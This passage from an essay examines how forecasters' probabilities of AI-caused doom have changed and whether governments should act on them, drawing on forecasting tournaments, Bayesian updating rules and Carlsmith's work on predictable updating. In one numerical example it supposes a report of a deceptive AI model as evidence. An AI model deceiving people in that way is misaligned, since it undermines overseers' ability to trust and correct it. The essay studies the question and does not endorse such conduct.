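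Other forecasting mistakes could raise or lower estimates of the risk. Someone who underestimated AI may also have underestimated how much it would help with computer security or safety research, and that help would lower the risk. But the Epoch AI group expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6 percent did. Anyone who was counting on public alarm to produce early precautions should have become more worried.

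On one question, the less worried forecasters also expected more progress. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic's probability that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030 was twice the median concerned participant's. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore slightly favors the skeptics' forecasts, but it gives no reason to adopt their p(doom) either.

Even if we ignore all these difficulties, the tournament's results would not change an outsider's estimate much. An outsider who trusted the superforecasters and AI experts equally would average their medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38 and 3 percent, and get 1.7 percent. Giving the experts 2.5 times as much weight because they forecast AI progress better would raise the average to 2.3 percent, and trusting only the experts would raise it to 3 percent. Justifying an estimate of 20 or 50 percent requires arguments about what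 powerful AI will do.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of doom. They see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a skeptic: past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record. Their example of a justified estimate is asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, there are no past cases and no tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave for their forecasts and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer. Scoring also cannot identify a forecaster who greatly exaggerates very rare dangers.

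Shendruk puts the case more bluntly, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She says a famous researcher's p(doom) rests on the researcher's reputation, not on physics and long records as a forecast of rain does. She adds that averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number.

Shendruk says studies show that experts' guesses are no better than yours or mine, but the tournament's participants easily beat the public, and taking the median made their forecasts better still. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, though, as the AI results show. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the participants showed this skill only on ordinary questions, and the lack of a link between accuracy and worry fits their view. They also say that if we trust anyone's estimates of doom, it should be the forecasting specialists', because subject experts forecast worse, but in this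 tournament the experts did as well as the specialists overall and better on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments used forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects. (Narayanan later became a co-author of the expert panel's report.) Milestone forecasts are easier to check, and many have proved too low. A government that had relied on the typical forecast would have been poorly prepared for 2026, but it could have noticed the error and corrected it.

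Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring inflates estimates of doom. Under one common rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. This incentive can't explain the tournament's medians, because no prize depended on the accuracy of people's own estimates for 2100. They also note that such rules reward people for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible, which is also the right number to act on, as it was in Bates's case.

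Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they said were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander pointed out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions are unnecessary or likely to increase it. Their better argument is that a state needs to justify limits on people's freedom to those it restricts, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the limits. But a state that waits for proof also risks people's lives.

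Refusing to state a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because any decision implies one. Take an invented law that would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. A catastrophe, in the tournament's sense, would kill at least 800 million people. If the government values each life at $1 million, the loss is $800 trillion, and the law is worth its cost if

probability × 0.5 × $800 trillion > $50 billion,

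which means a probability above 1 in 8,000. A government that believes the law would work and still rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not any minister ever mentions a number.

For a law this cheap, it hardly matters whose estimate is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament for such a catastrophe by 2050 was 0.73 percent, and that the panel's experts put it at 2 percent. Both are far above the threshold of 1 in 8,000. If the law instead cost $12 trillion, perhaps by delaying useful technology, the threshold would be 3 percent. The superforecasters and the panel's experts would then reject the law, while the AI experts from 2022, whose median was 5 percent, would pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is most serious for expensive measures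 like this, because the decision depends on differences between estimates that nobody can check.

The calculation also assumes that we know the law would halve the risk. A reader's comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that we can't get that figure from p(doom). We can estimate the danger from an asteroid if people do nothing, then ask how much a defense would help. AI has no clear "do nothing" case to compare a law with, because people create the danger, and the companies that build AI also work on making it controllable, since customers want products that do what they ask. Two governments could agree on a p(doom) of 10 percent and still disagree about a ban on some kind of AI, because one thinks the ban would reduce the risk and the other thinks it would drive development to less careful countries.

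People can also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would call someone an optimist at about a thousandth of that. But if Khan had called the risk "fairly low" instead of giving a number, nobody would have discovered the disagreement.

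## How much the estimates should have moved

Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 2.13 to 2.4 percent, even though AI advanced faster than they had expected. Plenty of evidence should barely change a person's mind, so such a small change isn't necessarily stubborn. To judge it, we need a standard for how much movement is reasonable. Probability theory has one, but it can be used to detect too much movement more easily than too little.

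### The rule for expected movement

If you knew that tomorrow's news would on average raise your estimate from 10 to 15 percent, you would have good reason to say 15 today. A rational person therefore expects the changes in her estimate to average zero. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely, though. Take again the forecaster who starts at 10 percent and gives a report of a deceptive AI model a 60 percent chance if doom is coming and 20 percent if it isn't, which makes 24 percent overall. The report would raise her estimate to 25 percent, and its absence would lower it to 5.26 percent. She will probably become less worried, but the unlikely rise is larger than the likely fall, so the average stays where it was:

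0.24 × 25 + 0.76 × 5.26 = 10 percent.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), two economists, showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* how far a rational estimate should move in total. They square each change in the estimate and add up the squares. For someone who starts at a probability *p* and eventually learns the answer, the total should on average be

*p*(1 − *p*).

The 2019 draft of their paper illustrates this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25 percent. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, for a squared change of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50 percent and then moves to either 0 or 100 percent, and the squared changes add up to 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

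The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty. It is largest at 50 percent and falls to zero when a person is sure either way. The rule also works over shorter periods, so the sum of the squared changes someone should expect this year equals her expected drop in uncertainty. A person who keeps changing her mind without becoming any surer is probably reacting to noise.

For a p(doom) of 10 percent, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. A jump of ten percentage points adds 0.01, so nine such jumps would reach that total. If evidence arrived at an even rate from now until 2100, the squared changes would average about 0.0012 a year, equivalent to a change of 3.5 percentage points every year.

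Toby Ord's unchanged "1 in 10" is consistent with this. His estimate covers a hundred years, so four years of evidence arriving at an even rate would typically move it by about 6 points, to 4 or 16 percent. Since he rounds to the nearest factor of ten, he would still say 1 in 10 either way.

Christiano's day-to-day variation is harder to reconcile with the rule. If someone's estimate goes from 50 percent to 66 the next day and 33 the day after, the squared changes add up to 0.13. That is more than half of the 0.25 total that a person starting at 50 percent should expect before learning the answer.

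### Why a flat estimate can be reasonable

The 0.09 is an average over all possible futures, and most of it comes from those in which doom happens. Suppose the person at 10 percent learns the answer all at once. She has a 90 percent chance of dropping to zero, a squared change of 0.01, and a 10 percent chance of jumping to 100 percent, a squared change of 0.81. If the danger instead fades slowly, and her estimate falls to zero in a hundred equal steps, the squared changes add up to 0.0001.

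Augenblick and Rabin conclude that a single record of estimates that barely move can't prove that the person who made them is irrational. Their test also can't distinguish a person who ignores evidence from one who never received it. If nobody learns anything about whether AI can be controlled until the 2040s, a rational estimate could barely change until then.

People disagree about how often useful evidence arrives. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that an estimate that starts at 50 percent and moves one point at a time takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0 or 100. If the answer becomes clear over ten years, that averages nearly five steps a week. A reader named Lawrence replied with the opposite case. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance that doom will strike without warning within the next ten years should lower the estimate by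 about a tenth of a point each week that passes safely, and would make a big change only in the week of the disaster.

Kwa and Lawrence agreed that the mathematics allows both patterns. Kwa's pattern seems closer to the situation with AI, since safety tests, incidents and research results arrive before any catastrophe. But people with high and low estimates disagree about how relevant this evidence is to the probability of doom.

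Survival by itself is weak evidence. In the 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, the AI experts' medians were 12 percent for a catastrophe by 2100 and 0.35 percent for one by 2030. Suppose one person holds both views, 2030 passes safely and she learns nothing else. Her new estimate should be

(12 − 0.35) ÷ (100 − 0.35) = 11.7 percent.

A superforecaster who put the probability of doom at 2.13 percent, with only 0.01 percentage points of that before 2030, would drop to 2.12 percent if 2030 arrived safely. A safe 2030 would also be weak evidence against the experts, favoring the superforecasters' numbers by a factor of only 1.003. A safe 2050 would be stronger evidence, because the experts put 5 of their 12 points before then and should drop to 7.4 percent.

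### The changes on one scale

The table shows the factor by which each change described so far multiplied the odds, where 1 means no change. The last column compares the squared change in probability with *p*(1 − *p*), the total of squared changes that someone whose first estimate is *p* should expect by the time they learn the answer.

| Estimate | Change | Factor on the odds | Share of expected total |
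|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, AI catastrophe by 2100, 2022 to 2026 | 2.13% to 2.4% | 1.13 | 0.03% |
| Skeptics' median, 2023 study | 0.10% to 0.12% | 1.2 | 0.004% |
| Concerned participants' median, 2023 study | 25% to 20% | 0.75 | 1.3% |
| AI experts' median for extinction, 2022 tournament | 6% to 3% | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Harvard audience's mean, one evening in 2026 | 50.5% to 56.9% | 1.3 | 1.6% |
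| Carlsmith, 2021 to 2022 | 5% to more than 10% | More than 2.1 | More than 5% |
| Robins, own reasoning, 2025 to 2026 | 37.5% to 42.2% | 1.2 | 1% |
| Robins, all things considered, 2025 to 2026 | 3.38% to 17.42% | 6 | 60% |

A factor of 1.13 is very small. A single observation would have the same effect if it had a 56.5 percent chance of appearing in a world heading for doom and a 50 percent chance otherwise. By comparison, the report of a deceptive model in the earlier example has a factor of 3.

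The rule describes one person's successive estimates, so it doesn't strictly apply to group medians, which can hide large individual changes or shift because different people answered. In the 2023 study, the change in the concerned group's median was 1.3 percent of its expected total movement, but for the participant who went from 60 to 30 percent in eight weeks, the figure was 37.5 percent.

A single number can miss a change of mind as well. Robins also estimates the chance that humanity comes close to doom but averts it. Between 2025 and 2026 he doubled that estimate from 7.3 to 14.6 percent, mostly by lowering the probability of comfortably safe futures, and his p(doom) doesn't reflect that shift.

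The two largest factors in the table belong to people who corrected their own earlier work. Robins changed his formula. Carlsmith decided his old number had been a mistake and has written about how he could have avoided it.

### Worrying now about what will be worrying later

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith says he realized fairly soon after publishing his 5 percent estimate of overall risk that it was too low. He had given a 65 percent chance that dangerous systems would be possible by 2070, so the 5 percent estimate meant he expected to be about 92 percent sure that things would turn out fine when he saw such systems. When he imagined facing a machine that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

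Carlsmith thinks other people make the same mistake. When a company releases a model that is better than the last one, people who fully expected the improvement become more worried anyway. He compares them to young men who sign up for a war. They would have agreed beforehand that the trenches would be awful and that friends would die, but they didn't feel it until they got there.

He gives an example with numbers. You are 80 percent sure that a certain future model will be frighteningly smart. If it is, you will put the chance of doom at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Your estimate today should then be

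0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent.

The danger feels unreal while it is still far off. You tell yourself that even a frighteningly smart model would mean only a 20 percent chance of doom, which gives 18 percent overall. Then the model arrives and you jump to 50. Someone who saw this coming could have made money by getting you to agree in advance to sell bets on doom too cheaply. Carlsmith advises working out how worried you will be in each possible future and taking the average now.

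The same logic limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. If your estimate had a better than even chance of doubling, the average of your future estimates would be higher than your present one. The chance of doubling can therefore be at most 1 in 2, and the chance of a tenfold rise at most 1 in 10. Someone with David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002 percent should give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 percent. Similarly, a pessimist at 99.99 percent should give at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever dropping to 99 percent. In 2025, Robins should have given himself at most a 19 percent chance of reaching his later estimate of 17.42 percent.

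Carlsmith applies this to people who are waiting for a respectable signal. Suppose a skeptic would raise their estimate above 1 percent if a leading scientific journal published the case for doom, and sees a 10 percent chance of publication within ten years. Then the skeptic's estimate should already be above 0.1 percent.

The weak point is the assumption that your later self will judge better. A person with a fear of flying knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to trust your later self is a judgment call. He trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more by then. But the inconsistency alone doesn't settle whether to raise an estimate now or plan to raise it less later.

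A predictable rise can also be rational. Katja Grace suggested an example to Carlsmith in which you are in a boat and 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk is 8 percent. A mile from now you will probably learn that the waterfall exists, and your estimate will rise to 10 percent. Ruth, the invented forecaster who gave an 80 percent chance of powerful AI and a 10 percent chance of losing control to it, is in the same position. She should expect to become more worried as powerful AI approaches, but only by two points. If she jumps to 50 percent when she sees it, she has either learned something surprising or made Carlsmith's mistake.

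Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect new evidence to move them toward the truth, but readers objected to some of the details. One described someone who sees a 1 percent chance of doom in every year until 2050. That person becomes less worried with each year that passes safely, and if doom comes in 2049, they will have been moving away from the truth the whole time. Another reader pointed to research by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets, where interest-rate forecasts seem to move in a predictable direction, and argued that this is normal when people are learning about something that changes slowly. If that is right, several years of growing alarm among AI researchers wouldn't show that they should have been more alarmed at the start.

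A third reader thought Carlsmith was too relaxed about estimates that go up and down. A rational person whose estimate is 20 percent can expect at most a 2 in 3 chance of it reaching 30 percent, and then at most a 7 in 8 chance of it returning to 20. Ten round trips should therefore happen less than half a percent of the time. Carlsmith, whose own estimate varies with his mood, mentions Grace's suggestion that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about.

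He also warns against taking consistency too far. Someone who says 0.1 percent one year and has good reason to say 10 percent the next should say 10, even if the jump makes the earlier estimate look foolish. That is sensible, but it means an outsider can't use the rule to tell whether a large change came from new evidence or an old mistake.

Participants in the 2023 study recorded what they expected to believe after certain events. One of those events, AI solving a famous mathematical problem, has since happened, so asking the same people again would show how well they predicted their own reactions. Members of the expert panel could be tested in a similar way in 2030, since they have already given separate estimates for slow and rapid progress.

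### Why the estimates moved so little

Estimates may have changed little because most of the news had little bearing on doom, or because people had expected it. In either case, we would expect estimates to stay flat while AI improves and to change when something happens that people consider relevant. The forecasters clearly hadn't expected the progress, but the first explanation fits well. Participants in the 2023 study said beforehand that a mathematical breakthrough would hardly affect their p(doom), and several concerned participants lowered their estimates when politicians and the public began to take the risk seriously.

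In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for very advanced AI was already 2060, so a typical superforecaster gave it at least even odds of arriving before 2100. If all the danger comes from such AI, becoming certain of its arrival would at most double their risk estimate, from 2.13 to about 4.3 percent. Compared with that limit, a rise to 2.4 percent looks cautious but not absurd. They may still have reacted too little, because faster progress can also make AI more dangerous when it arrives.

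Different starting assumptions explain why the camps disagree, but not why their estimates move so little. Suppose one person starts at 1 percent and another at 25, and both consider some new evidence three times as likely if doom is coming than if it isn't. They should move to 2.9 and 50 percent. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between them grows from 24 points to 47. Starting assumptions can explain the small movements only if they also affect how people interpret evidence. There is some sign of this in the 2023 study, where the same finding about AI's ability to survive on its own would have reassured one concerned participant and alarmed others.

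People sometimes cite a theorem that the mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976, which seems to rule out such disagreements. It applies to two rational people who started with the same probabilities and have since seen different evidence. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal.

For example, Ann and Ben both start at 10 percent. Ann sees evidence that triples her odds, which raises her estimate to 25 percent. Ben sees unrelated evidence that cuts his odds to a third, which lowers his estimate to 3.6 percent. When they share their estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Their evidence cancels out, so both return to 10 percent.

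The theorem doesn't settle the dispute about AI because it applies only to people who start with the same probabilities, and the 2023 participants disagreed even about whether extinction or survival was the claim that needed extraordinary evidence. If Ben had started at 0.1 percent, he and Ann could share everything they know and still have very different estimates. We can infer from a lasting disagreement that at least one of Aumann's conditions fails, but not which one or who is right.

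In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone with this habit would change their p(doom) too much from day to day and too little when something important happens. The variation in Christiano's estimates matches the first part of this pattern. The second part is hard to check because the two camps don't agree on any event that counts as strong evidence.

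Forecasters don't generally change their estimates too little. Augenblick and Rabin examined about 3,400 people's forecasts of 291 geopolitical events and found that the estimates moved 20 percent more than the rule allows. People whose estimates moved too much in one half of the year tended to repeat this in the next, so excess movement seems to be a lasting personal trait. But those questions came with frequent news and had answers, whereas the question behind p(doom) is still unresolved.

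Even with answers, we would need far more data to detect underreaction to AI. In simulations of people who moderately underweighted each piece of evidence, Augenblick and Rabin's test detected the bias 13 percent of the time with ten people's records and 63 percent of the time with a hundred. Each record contained a long series of estimates, while most rows in the table above have only two estimates.

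Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in the tournament mostly looked for confirmation of what they already believed. If so, high estimates should tend to rise and low ones to fall. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, uses this pattern to measure what it calls belief entrenchment. The better the starting belief predicts the direction of a change, the more entrenched the belief is.

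The cases mostly don't show this pattern. In the tournament, the superforecasters' low median fell further, but the AI experts' higher median also fell, by half. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants' changes were all downward, while the skeptics' went in both directions. Confirmation seeking may have made these changes smaller than they should have been, but it wasn't strong enough to push the two sides apart, even among people the organizers had chosen for their firm opinions.

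Most people who changed their answer at the Harvard evening raised it, and anyone could have guessed that a talk by Nate Soares would have that effect. But those rises are closer to one piece of evidence of predictable change than to many, because everyone heard the same talk. A listener who knows in advance that a speaker will argue for doom should become more worried only if the arguments are better than expected. If this talk was better than most of the audience expected, most of them should have raised their estimates together.

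If people are loyal to their own side, changes of mind should spread within a camp but not beyond it. Both groups in the 2023 study said they would respond mainly to a change of mind among people like themselves, which could reflect loyalty or an honest belief that the other side reasons badly. Carlsmith thinks embarrassment, status and group feeling hold people back more than any wish to be consistent. If he is right, people should change their minds more freely when they are anonymous. In the anonymous Harvard poll, the newcomers' estimates did move a good deal, but those of the self-described experts didn't go up at all, so how much people had already heard probably mattered more than anonymity.
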